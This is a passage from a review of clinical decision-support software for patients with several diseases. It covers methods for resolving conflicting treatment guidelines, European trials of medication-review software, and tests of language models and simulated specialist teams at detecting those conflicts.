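The beta-agonist inhaler and the warning can't be in the same plan, because each is an objection to the other. A plan that accepts the warning must include the muscarinic inhaler under the third rule, and nothing prevents it from including the vaccine. A plan that includes the beta-agonist inhaler leaves the warning out. The warning is an objection to this plan from outside, but the first rule provides an answer to it. The vaccine fits here too, and the program keeps the other inhaler out because it is an alternative. Two plans result:

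| | Inhaler | Warning accepted | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | Muscarinic | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan 2** | Beta-agonist | No | Yes |

In Domínguez and colleagues' table of the program's output, the row for the beta-agonist inhaler lists a contradiction with the warning, as the text does, but the row for the warning lists a contradiction with the muscarinic inhaler. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a muscarinic antagonist is not a beta-agonist, and the same table puts the warning and the muscarinic inhaler in one plan, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other.

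Both plans are consistent, but they aren't equally safe. Plan 2, the beta-agonist plan, avoids a contradiction by leaving out the warning, but the risk to the man's heart is unchanged. Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that this plan does not resolve the conflict. In the version they gave to doctors, the warning appeared as an explanation in the plan without a beta-agonist, and a separate tab listed the interactions the program had found in the beta-agonist plan. A doctor who looked only at the treatments in the beta-agonist plan could miss the reason to avoid it.

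Ranking the goals would settle this case. If the goals are to protect the man's breathing, prevent pneumonia and avoid an abnormal heart rhythm, Plan 1 meets all three and Plan 2 meets only two, so Plan 1 is the better choice whatever order the doctor puts them in. But if a patient preferred using the beta-agonist inhaler to heeding the warning, that preference would eliminate Plan 1 before the program compared the plans against the goals.

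The choice looks easy partly because this version of the model records only one effect for each recommendation. Muscarinic antagonists can make it harder to pass urine, which could matter to a man with an enlarged prostate. Until someone entered that effect, the program would treat the two inhalers as differing only in their effect on the heart.

All four recommendations also come from the same lung guideline, so the case resembles an ordinary caution more than a conflict between two guidelines. Domínguez and colleagues say that fully testing the approach will require several guidelines.

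### Where value judgements enter

Čyras and Oliveira use an example to show that the program can give opposite answers for identical medical facts when preferences and priorities differ. A patient has bleeding in the gut. One recommendation favours an NSAID, such as aspirin, to reduce clotting, and another advises against aspirin because it makes such bleeding worse. Aspirin is the only drug available. If the patient would rather take it than go without, the program recommends it. If the patient has no preference and the doctor considers avoiding bleeding more important than reducing clotting, the program recommends against it.

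The patient and the doctor may also disagree. Čyras and Oliveira's definitions use the patient's preference to rule out plans before using the doctor's priorities to rank the rest, so a bleeding patient who insisted on aspirin would get a recommendation for aspirin, which many doctors would refuse to prescribe. The designers fixed this order for every patient, so the patient's preference always overrides the doctor's priorities when the two conflict.

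A more elaborate case involves a patient with high blood pressure and breast cancer who also has a high temperature. One recommendation is that she *should* do gentle exercise to relieve pain and fatigue. Another is that she *must not* exercise while her temperature is high. Her doctor ranks pain relief first and avoiding a further rise in temperature well below it. The program recommends gentle exercise. TMR does record the difference between "must not" and "should not", but the argumentation rules use only the direction of the advice, so an absolute prohibition has no more force than a mild caution. (Čyras and Oliveira's list of results also credits the plan without exercise with relieving her pain, which doesn't follow from their rules, but gentle exercise wins either way.)

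A ranking of goals also doesn't reflect how likely each outcome is. If avoiding a bleed ranks above preventing a stroke, the program will reject both a drug that prevents ten strokes for every bleed it causes and one that causes ten bleeds for every stroke it prevents. Muth and colleagues' comparison of benefit and harm would distinguish the two drugs. TMR has fields for how often an effect occurs and how strong the evidence is, but Čyras and Oliveira omit them and plan to add some later.

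In constraint logic, the replacement rules contain the value judgements. A rule that always swaps an anticoagulant for a filter assumes that avoiding a brain haemorrhage is worth having a device inserted in a vein. Most patients would probably agree. The choice between clopidogrel and aspirin with a stomach drug is closer, and a patient who already takes 12 medicines might well prefer the option with fewer tablets. Fan and colleagues' program stores the physicians' solution to an unresolved conflict for future decisions. That saves time if the solution rests on a medical fact, but the program could also apply a solution based on one patient's wishes to someone else.

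These methods therefore need information that doctors often don't have. Čyras and Oliveira expect preferences and priorities to come from a discussion between patient and doctor, but call eliciting preferences "a vast problem by itself". The interview studies found that GPs seldom asked about goals systematically. ROAD2H's trial version didn't use this information, because the company that made the records system wanted to keep the screen simple. The program showed several plans and left the doctor to choose one without further help.

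### Time, dose and automatic detection

Developers usually test a method on a case of their own choosing, which makes their results hard to compare. Van Woensel, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods*, asked research groups to apply their methods to the same cases. The groups agreed on the features such software should have and wrote cases to cover them. Six groups then submitted detailed reports of their solutions, and all six solved two of the cases. The researchers compared how the methods detected interactions, represented ways of managing them, worked as software, and involved people.

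They concluded that no single method provided a comprehensive solution. They aimed to understand the methods and did not score them, so the study does not identify a best one. The developers described their own systems, and several of them, including Wilk, Kogan and Peleg, are among the paper's authors. Their descriptions of how the systems work are well informed, but they are not independent tests. A conclusion that every method falls short is easier to trust from these authors than a favourable one would be.

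Grgurić, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2024) later applied the same evaluation to TMR in *Evaluating the TMR Model for Multimorbidity Decision Support*. They found that TMR was one of the few methods to detect harmful interactions automatically and allowed more complex reasoning than some others, but that it handled time and dose poorly. Ten Teije and van Harmelen had helped to develop TMR, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

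| Method | What finds the conflict | What chooses the plan | Time and dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint logic | A solver with a list of harmful combinations | Replacement rules written by experts | Neither in the 2013 version described above |
| TMR | General patterns of actions and effects | Nothing | Neither |
| GoCom | Comparison of drug classes and physiological effects | A search for the plan that meets the most goals | Neither is among the conflicts that the 2020 version detects |
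| Argumentation | TMR's patterns | The patient's preferences, then the doctor's ranked goals | Neither in ROAD2H |

Timing matters because two treatments can interfere with each other only while their effects overlap. The calcium that Boyd and colleagues' hypothetical patient takes for her bones may reduce the level of her other osteoporosis drug, but taking the two several hours apart can prevent this. A program that doesn't represent time has to either report a conflict that spacing the doses would resolve or ignore the interaction altogether.

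A program that doesn't represent doses can only allow a drug or forbid it. It can't express a change of dose, which about half of the kidney disease interactions in Dumbreck and colleagues' study called for. It also can't add up doses. Zamborlini and colleagues point out that three recommendations may together cause an overdose that comparing them two at a time would not reveal.

Some methods have begun to fill these gaps. *Using constraint logic programming to implement iterative actions and numerical measures* (2013) extended Wilk's approach to cover repeated treatments and numerical measurements. *Decision support for comorbid conditions via execution-time integration of clinical guidelines* (Van Woensel, Abidi and Abidi, 2021) describes a method that combines guidelines during the patient's treatment and uses a planner to reconcile the timing of tasks. Experts still have to write the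 policies for combining the guidelines, and the planner relies on a judgement of how important each task is.

### The labour of writing and updating rules

Domínguez and colleagues found that encoding the COPD guideline required a lot of time from experienced clinicians and knowledge engineers (specialists in representing expertise in software). They say all methods of this kind have the same problem.

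Clinicians' time is expensive, so *A method for goal oriented guideline modeling in PROforma* tested whether people without medical training could encode guideline documents for a goal-based system. The results from nine information systems students were encouraging, but the students made both technical and conceptual errors. A conceptual error, such as attaching a drug to the wrong goal, can be harder to notice than a technical error that stops the program from running, because the resulting plan may look normal.

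Guidelines also describe the same thing in different ways. In an example from Zamborlini and colleagues, one source stores a blood pressure as "120/80mmHg" and another stores it as separate high and low values. A program can't compare the two until someone has linked them. Standard medical vocabularies reduce this work but don't eliminate it. Even a careful project can have errors at the last step. In ROAD2H, two recommendations reached the Serbian doctors in a faulty translation.

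A program built on clinical guidelines can go out of date when they change. ROAD2H used GOLD's 2017 edition, which sorts patients into four groups, A to D. GOLD's 2023 report merged groups C and D, so keeping the program current would have meant revising how it assessed patients as well as its list of treatments. Smaller changes can also have wide effects. After newer guidelines lowered the kidney function limit for SGLT2 inhibitors, a program with the old limit would have kept finding conflicts that no longer existed.

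The amount of work an update takes depends on the method. In TMR, an encoder can change one recommendation and run the same general patterns again. With constraint logic, experts also have to check every harmful combination and replacement rule that involves the affected drug, since a substitute that made sense under the old guideline may no longer be the best. In GoCom, a new use for a drug may require new goals and labels.

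Domínguez and colleagues suggest using language processing software to extract concepts from guidelines, then using TMR to represent them consistently. More recent projects have language models write the rules and pass them to a logic solver. This could make encoding much faster, but the solver wouldn't detect a wrong kidney threshold, so someone would still have to check the rules against the guideline.

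## Simulated cases and trials of decision-support software

In 2015, Fraccaro and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of decision support for multimorbidity, four of which merged guidelines, and found that none had rigorously evaluated whether the programs were usable or effective. Since then, developers have used simulated cases to show a few programs to doctors. Larger randomised trials have tested related software on real patients, with mostly disappointing results.

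### Simulated cases

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the ROAD2H team from testing its program in a lung clinic as planned. Instead, two doctors on the team invented 20 cases, and five lung specialists at a Serbian hospital worked through them in a records system that included the program. Domínguez and colleagues analysed 99 records of the specialists' decisions.

The specialists agreed with the program's GOLD group assignments (A to D) 97% of the time. This is a useful check that the program works, but specialists who apply the same guideline should nearly always get the same answer, because the group follows from symptom scores and the number of recent flare-ups.

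The program then listed suitable treatments in order of preference, and the specialists accepted one of them in 98% of cases. But they chose its first option in only 31% of cases, its second in 33%, its third in 24% and its fourth in 9%, so they seem to have paid little attention to the ranking.

A program that lists several treatments can easily include one that the doctor agrees with. If it lists four, and each has an independent 60% chance of suiting the doctor, at least one will suit the doctor in 97% of cases, even though the program is wrong about each treatment 40% of the time. A program could score even higher by listing every drug for the disease.

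In the last step, the program turned the doctor's choice of treatment into one or more care plans. The specialists accepted a plan unchanged in 72% of cases, and in another 27% they accepted one after removing two mistranslated recommendations. They also picked the plan at the top of the screen in 72% of cases, although the program had not ranked the plans. In the published example, the top plan contained the treatment the doctor had just selected, so in some cases the doctors may have been approving their own earlier choice.

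In that example, the program's top plan for the man with COPD and heart disease was the one with the beta-agonist inhaler, which leaves the conflict with his heart disease unresolved. A doctor who accepted that plan would still count as agreeing with the program.

The specialists also altered many of the cases. In 65 records, the data didn't match the written case, apparently because they wanted to see how the program handled other patients. Domínguez and colleagues compared the program's suggestions only with the choices of doctors who were using it, not with an agreed right answer or the choices of doctors working alone, so the test can't show whether the program improved doctors' decisions.

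Litchfield, Turner and colleagues (2022) tested a British prototype more directly on conflicts in *Automated conflict resolution for patients with multiple morbidity*. They turned guidance on COPD and osteoarthritis into logical constraints, much as Wilk's group had done for other diseases, and their program checked for clashes between medicines, lifestyle advice and appointments. A panel of clinicians reviewed the program's alerts and confirmed that they were clinically relevant. But a panel that sees only the alerts can't tell how many conflicts the program missed. To measure that, someone would have to search the same guidelines independently and compare the two lists.

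### Four randomised trials

Four European trials tested software that reviews the medicines of older patients with several diseases. Three of the programs used STOPP/START, a checklist of unsuitable medicines to stop and missing ones to start.

The largest hospital trial, *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021), recruited 2,008 patients at university hospitals in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. The patients were at least 70 years old, had three or more chronic conditions and regularly took five or more drugs. A research doctor and a pharmacist entered each patient's drugs, diagnoses and test results into a program called STRIPA. The two decided which of its suggestions made sense, discussed them with the hospital doctor and the patient, and sent a report to the patient's GP.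 The whole process took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

SENATOR tested a cheaper approach, sending the software's report to the hospital doctors without an expert to explain it. The trial enrolled 1,537 patients at six hospitals in Ireland, Scotland, Iceland, Belgium, Spain and Italy. All were at least 65 and had three or more chronic conditions, according to *Diabetes mellitus increases risk of adverse drug reactions and death*, a later analysis of the trial's data. The trial's published plan, *The effect of SENATOR*, describes a report that applied STOPP/START, pointed out interactions between drugs and between drugs and diseases, and suggested ways to prevent delirium without drugs. The doctors received the report once and did not have to follow it.

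The other two trials took place in general practice. In the PRIMA-eDS trial, Rieckert, Reeves and colleagues recruited 3,904 patients aged 75 or older who took at least eight drugs, from 359 practices in Austria, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom (*Use of an electronic decision support tool to reduce polypharmacy*, 2020). The software checked whether each drug had a recorded reason, then looked for interactions, contraindications and doses that were too high for the patient's kidneys. GPs or their assistants had to type in the patient's data (*Reduction of inappropriate medication in older populations by electronic decision support*).

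*Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care* (Jungo, Ansorg and colleagues, 2023) reports the OPTICA trial, which enrolled 43 Swiss GPs and 323 of their patients. The patients were 65 or older and had at least three chronic conditions and five long-term drugs. The GPs used a version of STRIPA themselves, chose which suggestions to pursue, and discussed these with the patient at the next appointment.

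The table gives each trial's main results. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A ratio below 1 favours the software in OPERAM, SENATOR and PRIMA-eDS, but a ratio above 1 favours it in OPTICA because that trial counted improvements.

| Trial | Main outcome | With software | Usual care | Ratio (95% interval) | Advice followed |
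|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERAM | Drug-related hospital admission within 12 months | 21.9% | 22.4% | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | About 42% |
| SENATOR | Adverse drug reaction within 14 days | 24.5% | 24.8% | 0.98 (0.77 to 1.24) | About 15% |
| PRIMA-eDS | Unplanned hospital admission or death within 24 months | 51.0% | 54.1% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | Apparently about 42% |
| OPTICA | More appropriate medicines after 12 months | 43% | 41% | 1.05 (0.59 to 1.87) | 28% of advice to stop a drug, 14% of advice to start one |
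| OPTICA | Fewer missing medicines after 12 months | 15% | 17% | 0.90 (0.41 to 1.96) | As above |

The OPERAM ratio is a hazard ratio and the others are odds ratios. The PRIMA-eDS figure for advice followed is inferred from Blum and colleagues' range of "about 15% to 42%" for uptake in SENATOR and PRIMA-eDS. The OPTICA figures for advice followed come from only seven of the 21 GPs who used the software, and these GPs may have been the most conscientious.

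Every interval includes 1, so none of the trials demonstrated a benefit on its main outcome. They differ in how much benefit they rule out. Blum and colleagues designed OPERAM to detect a 30% reduction in drug-related admissions. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but is compatible with anything from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase. OPTICA was much smaller, and its intervals are so wide that the software could have helped a good deal or done harm.

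PRIMA-eDS had the most encouraging result. By the end of the trial, 44.6% of patients in the software group were known to have died or had an unplanned admission, compared with 48.4% of the others. The percentages in the table are higher because the main analysis counted patients lost to follow-up as having had one of these outcomes. The software group was also taking about half a drug less on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

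Rieckert and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.82 (interval 0.68 to 0.98) when they looked only at patients who had followed the trial's plan. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but this analysis left out people who withdrew or missed the final visit. Leaving them out can make the two groups less alike, so the main analysis is more trustworthy.

### Why the advice made so little difference

Low uptake is the most obvious explanation. Doctors in SENATOR ignored about 85% of the software's suggestions. Patients in OPERAM received an average of 2.75 recommendations, of which doctors had carried out 1.16 after two months. OPERAM's higher uptake might mean that doctors respond more to people than to printed reports, and smaller trials support this. In an earlier single-hospital trial, a trained doctor explained STOPP/START advice in person, and colleagues followed more than 80% of it.

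However, the two trials' figures have different starting points, because in OPERAM the doctor and pharmacist had already discarded the suggestions they considered unsuitable. Among 826 patients with complete records, STRIPA produced 5,080 signals, or about six per patient, and the experts accepted 39% of them. If doctors acted on 1.16 recommendations per patient, they carried out roughly a fifth of what the software produced. That is not far above SENATOR's 15%, despite 97 minutes of expert help per patient in OPERAM.

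The experts' rejections also show that doctors are sometimes right to ignore an alert. The new drug the software suggested most often was a strong opioid for moderate or severe pain, and the experts accepted it only 3% of the time. If 39% of SENATOR's suggestions were also worth following, doctors who followed 15% missed at least 24 useful suggestions in every 100 but were right to ignore about 61. This is a rough estimate because the two programs differed.

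The experts also had no fixed standard for what counted as useful. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the Irish experts' acceptance rate was 27 percentage points higher than the Swiss experts' for signals to stop a drug and 31 points higher for signals to start one. In all four countries combined, experts were about 12 points less likely to accept advice to stop a drug for patients with more than nine conditions than for those with the fewest. The software's advice therefore seems to have been least suitable for some of the patients who needed it most.

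Irrelevant suggestions can also cause "alert fatigue", in which doctors start to ignore relevant ones too. OPTICA's most common recommendation was an annual flu vaccine, at 17% of the total. Jungo and colleagues think this was probably because practices seldom recorded vaccines in the medication list, so many patients may already have been vaccinated. A GP who has dismissed several such reminders may give less attention to a warning about bleeding.

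Some advice was sound but came at the wrong time. *Factors Affecting Prescriber Implementation of Computer-Generated Medication Recommendations in the SENATOR Trial* reports interviews with 14 doctors and 10 researchers from the trial, who described busy wards, reports that had little to do with the patient's acute illness, and gaps in the software's information about the patient. For example, stopping a long-term sleeping pill to prevent falls is usually good advice, but stopping it during a serious illness can cause withdrawal symptoms. Half of the patients went home within six days, and many hospital doctors may have seen patients' long-term medicines as the GP's responsibility.

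The OPERAM team tried to deal with this by writing to the GP. But the team had no direct contact with GPs, some of whom may not have acted on the recommendations or may have reversed the hospital's changes. OPTICA's GPs knew their patients and still rejected most of the advice in the cases they reported. Their most common reasons were that the current drugs were helping, that the advice didn't suit the patient, and that earlier changes had gone badly. Doctors gave similar reasons in the interview studies. Some of these judgements were probably correct, but OPTICA's researchers didn't check them individually.

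### Too little change to affect patients

Doctors also tended to follow the advice least likely to prevent hospital admissions. In OPERAM, they acted on 52% of recommendations to stop a drug with no clear purpose and 65% of those to stop a duplicate. They acted on only 24% of recommendations to start an ACE inhibitor for heart failure or coronary disease and 23% of those to start a statin for people with diseased arteries. Blum and colleagues note that such drugs are known to reduce drug-related admissions. Patients who already took nine or ten medicines may have been reluctant to add another.

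As a result, the two groups' prescriptions barely differed. Two months after the review, 41.8% of OPERAM's software group were taking a drug they didn't need, compared with 42.1% of the usual-care group. In the software and usual-care groups respectively, 70.1% and 71.4% were missing a drug they needed, and 55.5% and 58.3% had a clinically significant drug interaction. These differences could easily be due to chance. Blum and colleagues conclude that the intervention reduced inappropriate prescribing. Doctors did stop many unsuitable drugs, but this comparison gives little sign that they stopped more than they would have without the software. With prescribing so similar, a large difference in hospital admissions was unlikely.

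The goal of reducing drug-related admissions by 30% was also ambitious. The trial's assessors judged only 41% of first drug-related admissions to be preventable, because even a well-chosen drug can cause harm. The reviews would therefore have had to prevent roughly 70% of the preventable admissions. Few interventions that consist mainly of advice could be expected to prevent that many.

The timing of the measurements also matters. SENATOR's main outcome covered at most 14 days, which is long enough to detect a bleed or a fall but too short to detect most of the benefit of a statin. OPERAM followed its patients for a year after a single review, during which other doctors could have added new drugs. PRIMA-eDS avoided both problems to some extent, since its GPs were supposed to use the software at the start and at three more visits over two years. It also had the result most favourable to software,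 although the trials differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the repeated reviews.

Blum and colleagues describe a Danish trial that suggests what more contact might achieve. It enrolled 1,499 hospital patients who took many medicines. One group had close contact with the trial's staff, including motivational interviews, and the staff made follow-up calls to the professionals who looked after these patients outside hospital. This group was about 25% less likely than the usual-care group to return to hospital for any reason within 180 days. The reduction in drug-related admissions was similar in size but could have been due to chance. The trial tested people's work much more than software, so we may learn little from it about what a better program would do.

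None of the four trials found clear evidence of harm, and the researchers present this as reassurance that stopping drugs on the software's advice is safe. PRIMA-eDS provides the strongest evidence of safety because it was large and its patients actually took fewer drugs. OPTICA, with only 323 patients, was too small to reveal much about rare harms.

### How much of this was about guideline conflicts

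All four trials tested medication review, and resolving guideline conflicts is only part of that. A reviewer also looks for unnecessary drugs, duplicates, wrong doses and missing treatments. In OPERAM, ten of the STOPP/START criteria accounted for 70% of all recommendations. The most common recommendation by far was to stop a drug with no clear reason for its use. None of the ten criteria concerns a treatment that one disease's guideline recommends and another's forbids.

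The conflict between arthritis and heart failure appears in OPTICA's results. One STOPP rule, which advises against NSAIDs for people with heart failure or high blood pressure, produced seven of the software's 704 recommendations (1%). Even if every GP had followed that advice and all of those patients had benefited, the trial's overall result would hardly have changed.

STOPP/START also settles such conflicts in advance by giving heart failure priority over the use of an NSAID for pain. A program that applies the rule can keep the woman with the painful knee off ibuprofen without weighing her pain against the risk to her heart. STRIPA also didn't consider patients' preferences, although the doctors in OPERAM and OPTICA were supposed to discuss its suggestions with the patients.

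The disappointing results are therefore weak evidence against software that resolves conflicts between guidelines, but stronger evidence about how doctors respond to computer-generated advice. Such software would face the same obstacles, and doctors could find its suggestions even harder to accept, since following them may mean visibly breaking one guideline.

### Combining several guidelines in one care plan

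Two other European projects dealt more directly with conflicting guidelines. One, C3-Cloud, was an online system in which patients and their care teams shared a single care plan. It was for people with at least two of four conditions: type 2 diabetes, heart failure, kidney failure and depression. The software was meant to reconcile the guidelines for these conditions and suggest goals and treatments for the plan.

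von Tottleben, Grinyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Care Platform System (C3-Cloud) for Care Planning*, describe how the project planned to test the system in parts of Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About 150 patients and 62 staff would answer questionnaires about whether it was useful and easy to use. The researchers also wanted to follow at least 420 patients who used it and compare their use of health services with the records of similar patients who didn't. They drew the names of the people they invited at random, but this is not the same as a randomised trial. The invited patients could decline, and those who agreed to use a new online system may have been healthier or more confident with computers than the comparison group.

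The trial ran from November 2019 to April 2020. von Tottleben and colleagues report promising results for the system's acceptance and likely economic effects, but say that the pandemic limited what they could learn from the final phases. Health service use was a particularly poor measure in early 2020, when many people were avoiding hospitals. The planned measures also did little to test whether the software reconciled the guidelines correctly, since patients and staff could like a care plan with an unresolved conflict, especially if they didn't notice it.

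CAREPATH developed a similar system for older people who have several diseases along with mild dementia or milder problems with memory and thinking. The project's clinicians, from Germany, Spain, Romania and the United Kingdom, assessed 52 guidelines, selected 25 and combined them into one agreed guideline through rounds of voting. They settled the disagreements before anyone used the software for a patient, an approach similar to C-CHANGE's work on heart disease in Canada.

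Gencturk, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, explain how engineers and clinicians turned the combined guideline into software. The team drew each part of the guideline as a flowchart, decided where each piece of patient data would come from, and wrote 296 rules. The program presents its advice on two kinds of card. A suggestion card offers a specific item, such as a blood test or a referral, which the doctor can add to the care plan with one click. An information card contains advice that the team considered impossible or impractical to automate, so the doctor has to read it and decide what to do.

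The number of rules reflects how much work the team did, but not whether the rules are correct or help patients. Gencturk and colleagues emphasise that anyone can trace a rule back to the guideline text, which should make it easier to find mistakes and update the rules. The doctor still has to make some of the hardest decisions. One of their example actions is to consider any of four types of blood pressure drug while "also checking possible contraindications". Unless another rule supplies those contraindications, the doctor has to check the patient's other diseases for conflicts, much as they would with the original guidelines.

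## Tests of language models at finding and resolving guideline conflicts

CAREPATH's engineers and clinicians wrote their rules by hand. A language model can draft such rules from a guideline's text, or judge directly whether two recommendations conflict. Xie and Du compared these two uses on their 12 Chinese guidelines for SGLT2 inhibitors.

### From guideline text to rules

Xie and Du's system keeps only drug recommendations that name both a group of patients and an action. It passes each one through three "agents", which are copies of one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with different instructions. The first agent matches the diseases, tests and drugs to codes in standard medical vocabularies, so that different names for the same thing get the same code. The second turns the codes into statements that a program can check. For a guideline that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with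 type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45, these would include "has type 2 diabetes" and "eGFR is at least 30". The third joins the statements into a condition and picks an action from a fixed list, which includes recommend, consider, avoid, contraindicate and stop.

An author trained in both medicine and data science checked 565 of the resulting rules against the guidelines and accepted only exact matches. The agents had translated 80.1% correctly. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, they had left out a condition that the text only implied. A recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes", for example, might not repeat the word "diabetes", so the rule would also apply to people without the disease. Other errors included confusing one drug with another, reversing a threshold, and turning "should be considered" into "recommend". A reversed threshold is probably the most dangerous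 error, because the rule would look normal but give the wrong advice to nearly everyone it covered.

### How the solver recognises an overlap conflict

The rules then go to Z3, a logic solver. If two rules have the conditions C₁ and C₂, they can have an overlap conflict only if Z3 succeeds in three searches:

1. **C₁ AND C₂:** a patient who meets both conditions.
2. **C₁ AND NOT C₂:** a patient who meets only C₁.
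3. **C₂ AND NOT C₁:** a patient who meets only C₂.

All three searches succeed for the arthritis and heart failure rules on NSAIDs, because a person can have both conditions or either one alone. The rules also give opposite advice, so the system reports an overlap conflict unless it has a record that one rule takes priority.

The same searches identify the other types of conflict. Everyone with an eGFR below 30 also has an eGFR below 45, so Z3 can't find a patient who meets only the stricter condition. Any contradiction between the two rules is therefore a subgroup conflict. If neither condition can hold without the other, the contradiction is direct.

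Z3 checks only whether a patient is logically possible, so it allows any two diseases to occur together, however rare the combination, unless a rule links them.

### What the 2,442 overlap conflicts are

Xie and Du corrected the translation errors by hand before running the solver on the whole collection, so their counts describe the corrected rules.

| Type of conflict | Pairs found | Share of all conflicts | Pairs in the later test set |
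|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2,442 | 94.1% | 20 |
| Subgroup | 115 | 4.4% | 40 |
| Direct | 37 | 1.4% | 37 |

In the abstract, the share of overlap conflicts is 90.6%, which doesn't follow from these counts. Adding the 73 pairs of rules that repeat each other to the total gives 91.6%, which doesn't match either. Overlap conflicts are by far the most common type whichever percentage is right.

Xie and Du's count of conflicting pairs is less informative about medicine than it seems, because every rule that recommends a drug is paired with every rule that warns against it. If each of the 12 guidelines recommended SGLT2 inhibitors for diabetes and warned against them in people with low blood pressure, those 24 rules would form 144 conflicting pairs, though a doctor would see one contraindication. Fifty rules that recommend a drug and 50 that prohibit it for unrelated reasons would produce 2,500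 pairs, more than Xie and Du found.

Many of the 2,442 pairs are probably ordinary contraindications, like Xie and Du's low-blood-pressure example. Checking prescriptions for contraindications is useful, but it is a separate task from finding conflicts between guidelines and has its own tests. *MedGuardBench* (2026), for instance, contains 5,001 prescriptions for particular patients, covering 87 drugs and 17 categories of risk.

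The 37 direct conflicts may be an overcount too, since the test set has the same number under a label that also covers disagreements.

### GPT-5 against the combined system

To find out whether the solver was necessary, Xie and Du built a test set of 226 pairs of rules: 97 conflicting, 69 redundant and 60 unrelated. They gave it to four language models from 2025 and to their own system, this time without correcting its translations.

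| System | Conflicts found | Share of its reported conflicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 8% | 73% |
| Qwen-Max alone | 9% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5 alone | 19% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the solver | 90% | 83% |

GPT-5 found 18 of the 97 conflicts, and the combined system found about 87. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model used in the combined system, found only eight when it worked alone. The models also did worse when Xie and Du added one to eight irrelevant rules to each question, as an imprecise search of the guidelines might.

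However, the test favours the combined system. Xie and Du drew the pairs from their system's output, and clinical experts then corrected the labels. The experts could remove false conflicts, but conflicts the system never proposed were unlikely to enter the test. If translation errors were independent, both rules in a pair would be correct only about 64% of the time (0.801 × 0.801), yet the system found 90% of the conflicts. Some errors don't change how two rules relate, which would explain part of the difference, and the selection of pairs may explain some of the rest.

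The labels also follow the solver's definitions, which differ from a doctor's. For example, a model could reasonably answer "no conflict" for the two metformin rules, since a doctor can obey both. Similarly, a model might lose a mark for treating low blood pressure as an exception to a recommendation.

Overlap conflicts, the type that matters most in multimorbidity, make up only 20 of the 97. The models did particularly badly on these and on subgroup conflicts, but 20 pairs about one class of drug are a small basis for a general claim. Xie and Du conclude that translating text into logic is "the only reliable path" to detecting conflicts. Their results do show that a solver applies a fixed definition far more consistently than these four models did. But only an independent search of the guidelines could show how many of the conflicts that could harm patients their method finds, and the same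 is true of Litchfield and colleagues' prototype.

### A test of newer models

Models have improved considerably since GPT-5. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a different test from Xie and Du's, asking each model to plan diets for 76 invented patients, 44 of whom had diseases whose dietary guidelines conflict.

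One of these combinations is obesity with chronic kidney disease. Obesity guidelines favour plenty of protein during weight loss to preserve muscle, but patients with advanced kidney disease need to limit it. The prompt told the models to consider all the diagnoses together and did not mention any conflict. To earn the point, a model had to apply the protein limit and avoid advising rapid weight loss.

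The five commercial models and DeepSeek V4 Pro fully resolved between 57% and 89% of the conflicts, depending on the model and whether the case was in English or Turkish. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, resolved 5% in English and none in Turkish, and two small models adapted for Turkish resolved none in either language.

GPT-5's 19% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do for a patient, although comparing two isolated rules is a different task and may still be hard for them. Every model still scored lowest on conflicts. The models averaged 94% on avoiding forbidden foods but 59% on conflicts, even with half marks for partial answers. They averaged only slightly higher, 65%, on other required advice, so much of the difficulty may lie in producing a complete plan.

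A single dietitian approved the answer key, including how to resolve each conflict, and nobody tested those answers against patients' outcomes. Where two guidelines gave different numbers, Göz and colleagues accepted the whole range between them, so a model could pass without choosing between the guidelines. This is reasonable for a protein target but wouldn't work for a drug that the patient must either take or not. A panel of language models did most of the marking. The dietitian, who didn't know which model had written each answer, agreed with the panel on 90% of a sample of 300 items.

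### Simulated teams of specialists

Hospitals often bring several specialists together to discuss a difficult case, and some researchers have built teams of language-model agents that imitate this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested whether such a team resolves conflicts better than a single agent. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, in three arrangements:

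- **Direct answer:** the model proposes a treatment plan immediately.
- **Single agent:** the model plays a GP who lists the patient's goals, matches the current drugs to them and looks for conflicts before writing a plan.
- **Team:** the GP agent does the same, then calls in specialist agents for the conflicts it can't settle. They discuss each conflict for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, a mediator agent proposes a compromise.

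The four patients came from a set of test cases that clinicians had prepared for conflict-resolving software. One is a variation on the aspirin and ulcer case that developers of the older software used. A 76-year-old woman takes aspirin, and the drug that protects her stomach from it worsens her osteoporosis. The preferred solution in the answer key is to replace the aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the stomach drug, though the researchers also accepted keeping the stomach drug because current guidelines recommend it. Of the four models, only Qwen2.5 proposed the preferred solution, and it did so both as a single agent and as a team. The others tended to add or remove drugs without suggesting a substitute.

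Looking for conflicts before writing the plan helped in some cases. A 67-year-old woman on warfarin had received an antibiotic that interacts with it. All four models kept the antibiotic when they answered directly, but replaced it with a suitable alternative when they worked as a single agent or a team. For a man with kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, all four direct answers left a conflict between a drug and one of his conditions. Three of the four single agents and all four teams removed that conflict.

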